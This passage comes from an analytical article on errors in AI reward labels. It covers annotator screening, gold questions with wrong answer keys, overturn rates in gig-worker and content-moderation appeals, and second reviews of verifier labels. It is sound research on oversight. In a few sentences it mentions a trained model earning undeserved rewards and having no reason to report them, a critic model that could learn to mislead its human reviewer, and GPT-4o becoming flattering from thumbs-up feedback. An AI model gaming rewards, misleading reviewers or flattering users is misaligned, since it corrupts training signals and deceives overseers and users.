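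Screening can also remove careful people who hold a minority view. Suppose labellers compare pairs of answers, and 40% of the pairs have an obvious winner. On the rest, 70% of people prefer the warmer answer and 30% prefer the drier one. A careful labeller who prefers drier answers agrees with the majority on only 40% of the pairs, while a coin-flipper agrees on about 50%. A minimum agreement rate of 45% would therefore remove the careful labeller and usually keep the coin-flipper.

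In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring annotators by their self-consistency instead of comparing them with an expert, because annotators may legitimately disagree about preferences. An annotator who prefers dry answers would do well on this check, while one who flips a coin would give the same answer twice only half the time.

### Gold questions and wrong keys

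Gold questions avoid the problem of asking the majority, because the buyer sets the answers in advance. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. They use a reward model to select the pairs of answers where it is most confident which one people would prefer. For the 10% of pairs where the model was most confident, it agreed with the human labels more than 90% of the time on most of six public datasets.

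An experiment with 90 annotators compared these gold questions with explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who passed all the gold questions were more accurate on the other questions than those who failed at least one, and the gap was larger than with the explicit instructions. Annotators can easily spot an explicit instruction and follow it without reading anything else carefully.

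But a reward model that has learned to favour a soothing tone may confidently choose the dangerous warfarin answer as the key. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts filter the selected questions, which would help if the experts don't share the bias. If the pass mark is strict, even a few bad keys can make a careful labeller fail. A labeller who matches each key 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of matching ten in a row.

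Liu and colleagues also analyze how annotators adjust their effort when passing a test earns a bonus. If annotators' effort were fixed, adding gold questions would very quickly remove any doubt about who would pass. But a more precise test also lets annotators collect the bonus by working only slightly above the pass mark. The buyer's loss, compared with seeing everyone's effort directly, therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. If that rate holds for small n, going from 25 gold questions to 100 cuts the loss by a little more than half.

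CrowdFlower, a labelling platform later called Figure Eight and then bought by Appen, let workers contest gold questions. A buyer can also spot a wrong answer key from the failure rate, without waiting for objections. Suppose 80 careful labellers are each right 90% of the time and 20 careless ones guess between two answers. About 18 of the 100 will fail the question if the key is correct, and about 82 will fail if it is wrong.

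The failure count alone can't show what is wrong, though. A good gold question that catches a common mistake, such as choosing the soothing warfarin answer, might also fail 82 people. Workers' reasons can help distinguish the two cases. The buyer's answer is probably wrong if several workers cite a drug reference that contradicts it, and probably right if they write that the other answer sounded kinder. The number of objections is less useful, since everyone who fails has a financial reason to object.

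### Paid to guess the key

A wrong key can distort labels even if nobody fails a gold question. Suppose a labeller is 60% sure that A is better, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the buyer's key says B, perhaps because earlier gold questions favoured longer answers. If matching the key earns a $1 bonus, answering A earns an average of 30 cents and answering B earns 70 cents. The labeller can't tell which questions are gold, so it pays to answer B on ordinary questions of the same kind too.

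The stored label is then B, although the labeller's best judgment was A. If the labeller's confidence is justified, the label is right 40% of the time instead of 60%. Other labellers have probably learned the same lesson from the same gold questions. When they all try to guess one buyer's key, their mistakes go the same way and don't average out, as many independent mistakes do when people answer honestly. Agreement between labellers rises as the labels get worse, and the reward model learns a strong preference for B.

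This is a problem only if the buyer wants the labellers' own judgment. In one of the three roles Coyne distinguishes, labellers extend the designers' judgment, so predicting the designers' answer is their job. But if they are supposed to judge medical accuracy or report their own preferences, the incentive leads them to predict the designers' answer instead of giving the information the buyer is paying for.

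Appeals don't necessarily solve this. Suppose the labeller thinks there is a 30% chance that A is right and the key says A, a 30% chance that A is right but the key says B, and a 40% chance that B is right and the key says B. Assume the buyer always recognises a wrong key when somebody objects.

| What the buyer does about a wrong key | Chance of a bonus for answering A | Chance of a bonus for answering B |
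|---|---|---|
| Refuses all objections | 30% | 70% |
| Pays labellers who object, and lets the others keep their bonuses | 60% | 70% |
| Corrects the key and marks everyone again | 60% | 40% |

In the second row, labellers who answered honestly can recover their bonus, but guessing the key still pays better because those who matched the wrong key lose nothing. Honesty pays better only if the buyer corrects more than two-thirds of the wrong keys and marks everyone again. Taking back money may seem harsh to people who gave the answer the buyer had asked for. The buyer could let them keep the bonus and correct only the accuracy score that decides who gets more work, which would preserve part of the incentive to answer honestly.

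### Review at a labelling company

A labeller who loses an account can lose much more than one bonus. In 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work*, a workers' group reports that at least dozens of Mechanical Turk workers suddenly lost access to the site, and that some could not reach money they had already earned. Workers disagree about such removals. Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a platform for AI training work, and complained about people who try to cheat and then protest when they are removed without pay.

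Neither account shows how many removals were mistaken. *Voices of Workers* (Du and Lease, 2023) gives another reason for caution with such stories. In 26 discussions on a forum for Mechanical Turk workers, many objected to journalists portraying them as exploited, and one claimed that most high earners were too busy to post there.

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) reports rejection counts from IBM. For about a year, seven annotators inside the company and 40 from an annotation company wrote conversations for testing AI models that answer questions from documents. The arrangement resembles a developer buying labels through a vendor, although the annotators were writing conversations rather than grading a model's answers. IBM paid the inside group by the hour, and its researchers could talk to them directly.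 The outside annotators were paid for each accepted conversation, and the researchers could reach them only through an intermediary.

The outside company's reviewers rejected 309 of 800 conversations, or 39%. IBM's in-house annotators then read a sample of the conversations that had passed and accepted 69%, compared with 87% of their own group's work. If the sample was typical, about 42% of the original 800 would have passed both reviews.

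The first review therefore let through a good deal of work that the second group considered unacceptable. But the second reviewers judged their own group's work as well as the outsiders', and may have been kinder to conversations written the way they would have written them. The inside group also had more annotation experience and spent longer on each conversation, typically 60 to 75 minutes instead of 30 to 45. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled study, so we can't separate the effect of direct contact from the effects of experience and pay.

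For anyone setting up a review, the most useful finding may be that many of the faults in the outside group's early work came from difficulties the inside annotators had raised with the researchers before the rejections. IBM used the inside group's feedback to revise the guidelines and training videos for the outside annotators, who never commented on the training materials. Even so, three of ten outside annotators who had each written more than 100 conversations described the steps of the task in the wrong order, while all seven inside annotators described them correctly.

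The study has no estimate of how many of the 309 conversations rejected in the first review were good. The inside annotators could have estimated this by reading a random sample of the rejects, mixed with accepted conversations so that they didn't know which were which.

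## Deciding who may appeal, and reading the overturn rate

Where people can appeal a rejection, the overturn rate, which is the share of reconsidered decisions that are reversed, seems to supply the estimate that IBM's study lacked. But the rate depends partly on who appeals, which decisions the rules let them challenge, and what counts as a reversal, so a rate of 80% doesn't prove that most of the decisions were wrong. Drivers who have lost access to Uber and Lyft provide some of the clearest examples.

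### Four in five drivers reinstated

In July 2021, Seattle gave rideshare drivers a legal right to challenge deactivation, the loss of access to the app. The Drivers Union ran a resolution centre to help them. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) evaluated the centre's work up to January 2023 for the University of Washington. The evaluation reviewed 1,420 cases, according to *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023). About 80% of the drivers who got the union's help returned to the apps, after a median suspension of 111 days.

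One of them had driven for Uber for nearly ten years when two drunk passengers attacked him at the roadside. The police found him not at fault, but he lost access in September 2022 and didn't get it back until the following August.

Over half of the cases concerned minor issues, such as an expired for-hire licence, a scanned document where the company wanted the original, or a false finding in an automated background check. The false finding is a mistake, but a driver whose licence has expired should lose access until they renew it. That driver counts towards the 80% even though the original decision was right.

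The early cases were also unusual. Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* describes a long backlog of drivers who had lost access before the ordinance took effect. At first, background checks were the most common cause of unwarranted deactivations. For example, a reviewer might need only one document to settle a case where a driving record showed an accident that wasn't the driver's fault.

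Some reinstatements also come from bargaining. The union's staff told Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (*FareShare*, 2025) that most cases settle before the final stage, and that the union counts a case as successful if the driver is satisfied with the result. A company may well reinstate a driver it still believes was at fault if arbitration would cost more than reinstatement.

Lyft objected that the researchers had looked only at cases from the resolution centre and ignored the other ways drivers could ask for a review. This is a good reason not to apply the 80% to all appeals, though it doesn't show whether the overall figure would be higher or lower. Drivers with simple problems may have solved them through the companies' own support staff, leaving the union with harder cases. Drivers with hopeless cases may not have gone to the union at all. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues cite the study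 in their introduction as showing that platforms overturn 80% of deactivations on appeal, but later correctly limit the figure to drivers who qualified for representation.

The researchers also found that drivers of colour and white drivers lost access at similar rates, but that drivers of colour won reinstatement more often. They concluded that the companies were deactivating drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved. That is plausible, but differences in who appeals could produce the same pattern. Suppose each group has 100 deactivations, 40 of them wrong, and 30 of those 40 drivers appeal and win. If 10 rightly deactivated drivers of colour and 20 rightly deactivated white drivers also appeal and lose, the success rates are 75% for drivers of colour and 60% for white drivers, although the companies made the same number of mistakes in both groups.

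### Two success rates in New York

In October 2025, two drivers' organisations in New York gave nearly opposite accounts of how appeals turn out. Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports that in a New York Taxi Workers Alliance survey of 341 deactivated drivers, 95% of the 154 who had appealed to Uber were still locked out, as were 98% of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft. The Independent Drivers Guild replied that it had got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in the previous year, or 90% of the cases it opened.

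Both organisations had a stake in the argument. The alliance supported a bill to restrict deactivations, while the guild, which Uber partly funds, opposed it. The guild suggested that the alliance had been misled by fraudulent survey responses. Lyft called the findings unrepresentative of its drivers, and Uber also disputed the report. But both figures could be accurate.

If 4,000 reinstatements were 90% of the guild's cases, about 440 drivers lost their appeals. If a survey reached all 440 but only 23 of the drivers who won, 95% of the appeals in it would be failures. That sample would be very lopsided, but the alliance was looking for drivers who had lost their accounts, and a driver who was back at work within a week had little reason to take part.

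The two groups probably also had different kinds of cases. A guild spokesperson told Wishnia that companies often deactivate drivers "permanently" over late vehicle inspections or missing paperwork, then reinstate them once the drivers fix the problem. Riders' accusations are harder to disprove. In the alliance's survey, 37% of drivers deactivated by Uber and 43% of those deactivated by Lyft blamed alleged customer complaints, and many had never learned when the supposed incident took place. Khafagy (2025), in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*, adds that the review panel Uber developed with the guild doesn't hear drivers accused of theft or assault.

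The guild's total is hard to check. Uber said it had permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, which Wishnia calculates as about 1,500 people. That rate would mean only about 3,000 a year, so the guild's 4,000 probably include temporary suspensions or older cases. Uber could not confirm the guild's figure and said the guild also submits cases more than a year old.

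### The same overturn rate with different numbers of errors

Even with a perfect reviewer, the overturn rate can differ greatly from the error rate. Suppose graders reach 10,000 verdicts and 500 of them (5%) are wrong. People appeal 40% of the wrong verdicts, which is 200, and 2% of the 9,500 right ones, which is 190. A perfect reviewer reverses the 200 wrong verdicts and upholds the rest, so the overturn rate is 200 out of 390, or 51%. The other 300 wrong verdicts remain because nobody appealed them.

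In general, if e is the share of verdicts that are wrong, a is the share of wrong verdicts that people appeal and b is the share of right ones, then:

overturn rate = a × e / (a × e + b × (1 − e))

Someone who knows only the overturn rate has one equation with three unknowns. The table shows how little it reveals about 10,000 verdicts.

| Wrong verdicts | Share of wrong verdicts appealed | Share of right verdicts appealed | Overturn rate | Errors left |
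|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 2% | 51% | 300 |
| 500 | 10% | 0.5% | 51% | 450 |
| 500 | 40% | 10% | 17% | 300 |
| 100 | 40% | 2% | 17% | 60 |
| 1,500 | 40% | 2% | 78% | 900 |

If a small fee or a long form makes everyone a quarter as likely to appeal, the overturn rate stays at 51%, but the number of uncorrected errors rises from 300 to 450. If appealing becomes so easy that people challenge 10% of the right verdicts, the overturn rate falls to 17%. Appeals still correct as many errors as before, but the reviewer has far more to read. A manager whose target was a lower overturn rate could reach it by encouraging hopeless appeals.

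The overturn rate can also hide the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the reviewer in the first row is right only 90% of the time. The reviewer then reverses 180 of the 200 wrong verdicts and 19 of the 190 right ones. That is 199 reversals out of 390, again 51%, but 339 errors remain instead of 300.

To estimate the error rate, someone has to check verdicts that nobody appealed. The first row has 9,610 of these. If a careful reviewer rereads 400 of them, chosen at random, about 12 or 13 should turn out to be wrong, which gives an estimate of about 3%, plus or minus 1.7 points. That margin is wide, but the estimate would still rule out half of the verdicts being wrong.

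### What the laws give a deactivated worker

Recent laws specify much of what an appeal needs. Seattle's 2025 ordinance covers food delivery, cleaning and many other kinds of app-based work, but not rideshare driving, which state law regulates. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Workers Guide to Deactivation Rights* (2025), a company must normally give 14 days' notice before deactivating a worker, name the specific incident, and hand over the records it relied on. The worker has 90 days to appeal, and the company has 14 days to reply and must provide a real person to contact. The company must be able to show that the worker more likely than not broke its policy.

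Companies can skip the advance notice in cases of "egregious misconduct", and the office has found that most of the deactivations it hears about fall under this exception. The guide warns that a company could invoke it without any violence, by describing a long delivery route as fraud or a failed selfie check as a security problem. In these cases, the worker can appeal only after losing access.

The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* explains that until 1 June 2027, the city may investigate only whether a company followed the procedure, not whether it had a permissible reason for deactivating a worker. A company could meet every deadline and still reject every valid appeal, and the worker's only remedy would be a private lawsuit. Companies must send the city data every quarter, and the office's reporting guide (2025) includes deactivations,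 reinstatements and challenges. The city may be able to use these counts to calculate what share of deactivations workers challenge, a number missing from both sides of the New York dispute.

Rideshare drivers in Washington State can appeal deactivation under a law that Uber, Lyft and the Drivers Union backed. The union runs the state's resource centre and represents drivers who have lost access for three or more consecutive days, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. It interviews the driver and asks the company for its reasons. If there is no settlement, a panel decides whether the company had just cause. The panel must include a neutral person both sides accept, and it can make binding decisions and award back pay. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues report that lost earnings are estimated from the driver's daily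 average over the previous 12 weeks, with 12% interest.

GeekWire reports that under Uber's agreement with the state, drivers can't appeal if the company deactivated them for assault, harassment, discrimination, fraud or drunk driving. These accusations are the most likely to depend on whose account the reviewer believes. Excluding them probably raises the overturn rate, and it leaves drivers with no appeal under the agreement against the charges that could damage them most.

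Companies have challenged such laws in court, with mixed results. In *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), the Ninth Circuit refused to block Seattle's ordinance while a free-speech challenge continued. Morse (2026), in *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*, reports that by June the companies were asking for a rehearing. New York City passed a law requiring 14 days' notice for rideshare drivers, but a federal judge blocked it a week before it was due to take effect in July. The judge thought the law protected too narrow a group to justify interfering with the companies' contracts, according to Wiessner (2026) in *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing*. Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* describes the unions' attempt to have the block lifted.

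The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. The worker can demand written reasons and ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies directly, so a courier whose country missed the deadline may still be unable to enforce these rights against a platform.

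### Disputes over social media posts

The EU's Digital Services Act gives social media users a similar right to challenge decisions about posts and accounts. They can complain to the platform and also take the dispute to an independent body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them.

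Missing outcomes can greatly change a reversal rate, even one based on millions of complaints. Maynard, a blogger who analysed the official data for the second half of 2025, found that platforms had reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not break down the results. The combined reversal rate would be 28% if it had rejected them all and 56% if it had granted them all. Maynard also warns that platforms define a complaint differently.

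Outside bodies reverse a larger share of the decisions they examine. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified dispute bodies, checks whether a platform followed its own rules, with reference to human rights. According to its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026, it made 2,907 decisions in which it could review the content, and it overturned the platform in 59% of them.

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned |
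|---|---|---|---|
| To restore their own content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| To remove someone else's content | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| To restore their own account | Over 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% |

The overall overturn rate of 59% depends on the mix of disputes. If the centre had reviewed equal numbers of each type, the rate would have been 50%, with no change in how well the platforms moderated. The 63% for content left up is also a poor guide to ordinary posts, because people report posts they think break the rules. Three organisations that look for hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, and the centre overturned 68% of those decisions.

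In another 7,378 cases, the platform never sent the content, and the centre ruled for the user by default. Adding these to the reviewed cases would raise the overturn rate to 88%. Another certified body, User Rights, publishes a headline rate of 84.4%, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work at User Rights. The rate was 72.1% in cases where User Rights carried out a substantive legal review.

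A ruling also changes nothing if the platform ignores it, which platforms can do because the rulings aren't binding. Eder and colleagues report that platforms handled content in line with User Rights' recommendations in 64.9% of cases, with about 90% at TikTok and 13% at Meta's platforms. These figures overstate compliance because they include rulings that upheld the platform, which then had nothing to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and under 7% at Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful of cases in which a platform carried out its rulings for the three organisations that look for hate speech.

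### Keeping the evidence

Many of the default rulings happen because the centre can't see the disputed content. When a platform deletes a post, it may hold the only copy. If the post is still up, the centre can use the user's link to judge it without the platform's help. The centre had to decide about two-thirds of its cases on removed content by default, compared with about a third of those on content left up. It rarely got the material for suspended accounts, and platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post that had caused the suspension.

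Drivers can lose their evidence in the same way. Staff at the Drivers Union told Nagaraj Rao and colleagues that some drivers were completely locked out of the app and couldn't retrieve the 12 weeks of earnings needed to claim back pay. Seattle therefore advises workers to save copies outside the app and requires companies to keep a file on every deactivation for three years. The file must contain the notice, the policy in force that day, the date the investigation ended and all correspondence about the appeal. If a company fails to keep the file or hand it over, the law presumes the company violated the worker's rights unless the company can prove otherwise.

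Presumptions and default rulings stop a company from winning a case by losing the evidence, but they don't show that its original decision was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe agreed with the platform in about two-thirds of the account suspensions it could examine. If the suspensions it couldn't examine were similar, most of its default rulings on accounts favoured users who had broken the rules. They may not have been similar, because the platforms determined which cases it could see.

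A developer with an incomplete record of a reward label should drop the label rather than reverse it. If 90% of labels are right, reversing 100 with incomplete records would correct 10 and spoil 90, while dropping them would lose only those 100 labels. Deciding for the objector by default may still be sensible when the dispute is over a labeller's pay.

To avoid losing labels this way, the developer should save the question and both answers exactly as the grader saw them, including their order. It should also save the instructions in force at the time, any source text the grader could consult, and the grader's identity and reasons. It should record which reward models it trained on the label, so that it knows what to retrain after a successful challenge. Appeals should also be decided quickly, because a training run could easily finish within the 65 days that Appeals Centre Europe took on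 average.

### Why one party's appeals leave half the errors alone

An appeal process that works perfectly can still miss a whole class of errors. The argument has three premises:

1. A party appeals only when it expects the new verdict to be better for it.
2. A graded party gains when a bad grade becomes a good one, and never when a good grade becomes a bad one.
3. Reviewers reconsider only the verdicts that somebody appeals.

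It follows that if only the graded party has standing, every correct reversal removes a false negative and every false positive stays.

Self-interest makes the first premise mostly true. A conscientious worker might report being overpaid, but a process that relied on such reports would find few errors. The second premise holds for drivers, posters and anyone else whose pay or access depends on the grade. Whether it also holds for a model that objects to its own grades depends on what its developer rewards.

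Suppose the 10,000 verdicts are reward labels on single answers, half of which are good and half bad, and the 500 errors are 250 false negatives and 250 false positives. All 200 successful appeals concern good answers that graders had marked as bad.

| Stage | False negatives left | False positives left |
|---|---|---|
| Before any appeal | 250 | 250 |
| After appeals to a perfect reviewer | 50 | 250 |
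| After appeals to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time | 70 | 269 |

The less accurate reviewer granted 19 undeserved appeals, which nobody had a reason to contest, so there were more false positives than before. A persuasive appellant would make this worse. Graders may also become more lenient if only their harsh verdicts bring complaints. Mechanical Turk requesters, for example, approved bad work to avoid arguments.

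These appeals would still help on balance if the errors were random. J, the earlier measure of how strongly rewards favour good answers, would rise from 0.90 to 0.94 with the perfect reviewer and to about 0.93 with the imperfect one. But repeatable false positives did the most damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, and appeals would not correct these because a model that has learned to earn undeserved rewards would have no reason to contest them.

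The third premise is the easiest to make false, because a reviewer can look beyond the label under appeal. Suppose a wrong answer key rejects every correct answer about warfarin and accepts every answer that repeats the key's mistake. An appeal over one rejected answer reveals the mistake, and once the developer corrects the key and regrades everything, the undeserved rewards disappear too. This won't work if the two kinds of error have different causes. If a judge rejects an unusual drug name and also accepts empty answers, an appeal over the drug name won't stop it from accepting empty answers.

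Pairwise comparisons are another exception. If a labeller prefers the soothing warfarin answer to the safer one, an advocate for the safer answer can appeal, and reversing the choice also lowers the soothing answer's score. Every wrong choice therefore gives the losing side a reason to appeal. But if both answers are dangerous, neither side gains by pointing that out, and the less dangerous answer still wins.

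With group-based training, the effect is smaller. Suppose a model writes eight answers, two of them right, and the verifier accepts one right answer and one wrong one. By the earlier formula, the wrong answer gets a weight of +1.73. A successful appeal for the other right answer raises the group's average and lowers that weight to +1.29. Training still pushes the model towards the wrong answer, but less strongly.

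The Digital Services Act deals with the problem by allowing appeals both from people whose posts were removed and from people who reported posts that stayed up. At Appeals Centre Europe, people who wanted content removed brought 39% of the eligible disputes, but they account for about 1,350 of the 1,714 decisions that the centre overturned after seeing the content. If only the owners of posts and accounts had been able to appeal, nearly four-fifths of those reversals would not have happened.

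### Who could object to an undeserved reward

The closest equivalent to a person who reports a post is a user who gets a bad answer. A patient who bled after taking ibuprofen with warfarin on a chatbot's advice has good reason to complain, and knows the outcome, which the labeller didn't. But the patient saw only the finished model's answer and never saw the label that helped produce it. The developer would have to search the training data for approved answers that gave similar advice, and by then the training run would be over.

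Users also fail to report errors that they can't recognise or that they enjoy. Few people will report an answer for agreeing with them, and OpenAI found that thumbs-up clicks had apparently helped make GPT-4o more flattering. User complaints are therefore most useful for deciding where to look for errors. The number of complaints is as poor a measure of the error rate as the number of drivers' appeals.

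Auditors can work before training starts, without waiting for harm, provided that the developer lets them see the answers that earned high rewards. The developer can pay them the same whether or not they find an error. Like auditors, the organisations that bring disputes under the Act can look for a particular kind of failure. One of them, digiQ, reported hateful posts in Slovak, most of which had either escaped the platforms' filters or never been assessed. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the cases where it saw the content. An auditor of reward labels might similarly concentrate on answers in less common languages, or on medical answers that only generalists had graded.

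Expert time is the main obstacle. In the example, graders approved 5,000 answers, and 250 of those approvals were wrong. If a pharmacist charges $60 an hour and takes five minutes to check an answer, each check costs $5. A pharmacist who checks approved answers at random finds an average of one false positive in every 20, so finding each false positive costs about $100.

A second model could do the searching more cheaply. Its developer would reward it for finding approved answers that don't deserve their grade, which the graded party has no incentive to appeal. Suppose it challenges 60% of the 250 false positives and 2% of the 4,750 good answers that graders rightly approved. The pharmacist then reads 245 answers, of which 150 are false positives, at a cost of about $8 per false positive. If the pharmacist is right 90% of the time, the review removes 135 false positives and creates about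 10 new false negatives. These rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones by planting known errors among the approved answers.

If the opposing model earns 1 point when the reviewer upholds a challenge and loses nothing when the reviewer rejects one, its best strategy is to challenge everything. If it loses p points for a failed challenge, it should challenge only when its chance of success is above p / (1 + p). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 20% for a quarter of a point. The lower penalty makes sense where a missed error could be dangerous, as with drug interactions, because the pharmacist then reviews more doubtful answers.

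The opposing model could also learn to mislead the reviewing pharmacist, because it earns points whenever the pharmacist sides with it, even if it is wrong. Requiring it to quote the drug reference that contradicts an answer would give the pharmacist something to check. If it was trained on the labels it is supposed to challenge, it may share the graders' biases. Training it on labels from pharmacists who worked independently of the original graders would reduce that risk.

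## Running a second review of reward labels

A developer can run a second review of reward labels without waiting for anyone to object. It can choose which labels to reread, who rereads them, and what happens when the second verdict differs from the first. It has to make these choices carefully, because a second review can make the labels worse.

### When a second verdict is an improvement

If a reviewer's verdict always replaces the first label, the review reduces errors only when the first labels are wrong more often than the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer is right 90% of the time, whether or not the first grader was. If 38 of 100 labels were wrong, the reviewer corrects about 34 of them, misses 4, and wrongly changes about 6 of the 62 that were right, which leaves about 10 errors. If only 5 labels were wrong, the reviewer corrects 4 or 5 but wrongly changes 9 or 10, which leaves about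 10 errors, twice as many as before.

The relevant error rates are those for the labels under review, which may be far from the average. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time overall may be wrong about most pairs in which the more soothing answer is the dangerous one. The developer can estimate a reviewer's accuracy with gold questions, whose correct answers are already known. If the reviewer gets 90 out of 100 right, the true accuracy is probably between 83% and 95%.

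A reviewer who is less accurate than the first graders can still be useful if the second verdict doesn't automatically replace the first. With 5 wrong labels in 100, the two verdicts differ on about 14 labels, and the first grader was right about two-thirds of those, so overturning all 14 would add more errors than it fixed. Dropping them leaves 86 labels with an error rate below 1%, if the two people make their mistakes independently. Sending the 14 to a pharmacist who is right 98% of the time keeps all 100 labels and also leaves less than one error on average. Dropping them costs less, but the disputed items are probably the hard ones, from which a model might have learned the most.

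### Which labels to reread

Reviewing a random sample shows about how many labels are wrong, including those nobody suspects. It is a poor way to correct them, because a 5% sample contains only about 5% of the errors.

A second review can find many labeling mistakes by checking the items on which two graders disagree. If each grader is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they differ on 32% of items, and those items include four-fifths of the first grader's mistakes. But if both graders wrongly prefer a soothing answer about warfarin, they agree, and nobody rechecks the label.

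An AI judge can also flag suspicious labels for a person to check. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, the human reviewer is right 95% of the time, and each review costs $5. The AI judge flags 1,200 labels, half of them wrong.

| What the reviewer reads | Labels read | Errors corrected | Right labels spoiled | Errors left | Cost of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 950 | 450 | 500 | $50,000 |
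| A random 5% | 500 | About 48 | About 23 | 975 | $2,500 |
| The flagged labels | 1,200 | 570 | 30 | 460 | $6,000 |

Reading only the flagged labels takes about an eighth of the work of reading everything and leaves fewer errors, because the reviewer has fewer correct labels to change by mistake. But the reviewer never sees the 400 wrong labels that the judge missed. If those have a common cause, such as a bias toward warmth that also affects the judge, the remaining errors are more systematic than the original ones. Reviewing a small random sample of the unflagged labels would help detect this.

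### Rechecking a verifier's rejections

Some developers recheck only the answers that a verifier rejected. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that many such answers were correct. A model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. Prime Verifier, a widely used program that already allows for some differences in notation, rejected 226,000 of the properly formatted answers. Two AI models then compared each rejected answer with the answer key, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers read 200 of these and agreed with the models on 199.

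The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, and it amounts to less than 9% of all the answers, of which there were about a million. The most common cause was a difference in wording. For example, the verifier rejected "odd" when the key read "Any odd number of participants". Other answers used a different notation, such as "k < −5" where the key gave the interval from minus infinity to −5.

These rejections waste training questions. In one comparison from a training run with eight answers per question, the verifier marked all eight answers wrong for 50% of the questions, while the AI models did so for 35%. In the 15% of questions that make up the difference, the model being trained had given at least one right answer, but every training weight was zero.

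Using two large models to recheck every rejected answer during training would be slow and expensive. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a small model, TinyV, on 159,000 examples that the large models had labelled. TinyV checks an answer only after Prime Verifier has rejected it, and it can change the reward from 0 to 1. It added about 6% to training time. The table gives the accuracy of two models trained with and without TinyV.

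| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% → 68.7% | 62.7% → 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% → 73.4% | 79.8% → 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% → 43.4% | 48.2% → 53.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% → 32.4% | 38.0% → 37.0% |

The gain of 10 points is close to a best case, because the researchers built HardVerify-Math from 250 questions on which Prime Verifier rejects right answers and chose the training questions for the same fault. On the other three tests, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 4.8. Both figures come from AMC, where each question is worth about 1.2 points, so the largest gain is four questions. The verifier also graded these tests and may have rejected some right answers there too.

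TinyV reviews only answers that the verifier rejects, so it can't find false positives. Like an appeal by the graded party, it corrects errors in only one direction. It also adds false positives when it mistakenly accepts a wrong answer that the verifier rejected.

Whether a second review helps depends on what share of the rejected answers are right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard questions and gets 50 right. The verifier rejects 10 of the right answers and accepts 19 of the 950 wrong ones. A second checker then restores 9 of the 10, but also accepts about 47 (5%) of the 931 wrong answers it reads. The recheck raises the share of rewarded answers that are wrong from 32% to 57%. It does harm because only about 1% of the rejections were mistakes, far below the checker's own error rate. If 38.5% of the rejections were mistakes, the same checker would help a great deal.

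A developer can also recheck only the successes. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, did this for reward models that score each step of a solution. To label a step automatically, a program has a model continue from it eight times and counts the step as right if any continuation reaches the correct answer. A wrong step therefore passes if a continuation corrects the mistake and reaches the answer. Xie and colleagues had an AI judge read the successful continuations and discount those that succeeded only by correcting the step. For one of the models they tested, the labels' agreement with human labels rose from 61% to 68%.

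A reward model trained on the original labels scored 30.4 on a test of finding wrong steps, and one trained on the rechecked labels scored 44.3. The score, F1, is high only if a model both catches errors and doesn't flag correct solutions. The researchers then used the reward model to overwrite labels that were far from its own scores and retrained it several times, which raised F1 to 57.4. The practical benefit was smaller. When the final reward model chose the best of eight answers, it was right 75.9% of the time, compared with 75.8% for taking the most common answer.

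### Sending doubtful labels to people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to choose which labels people should check. GPT-4o first labelled two public datasets, HH-RLHF and a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels and ranked the pairs by how strongly its scores supported each label. They flipped the labels that the scores contradicted most strongly, without human review. People labelled the next pairs in the ranking, where the contradiction was weaker. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the improved labels and repeated the process.

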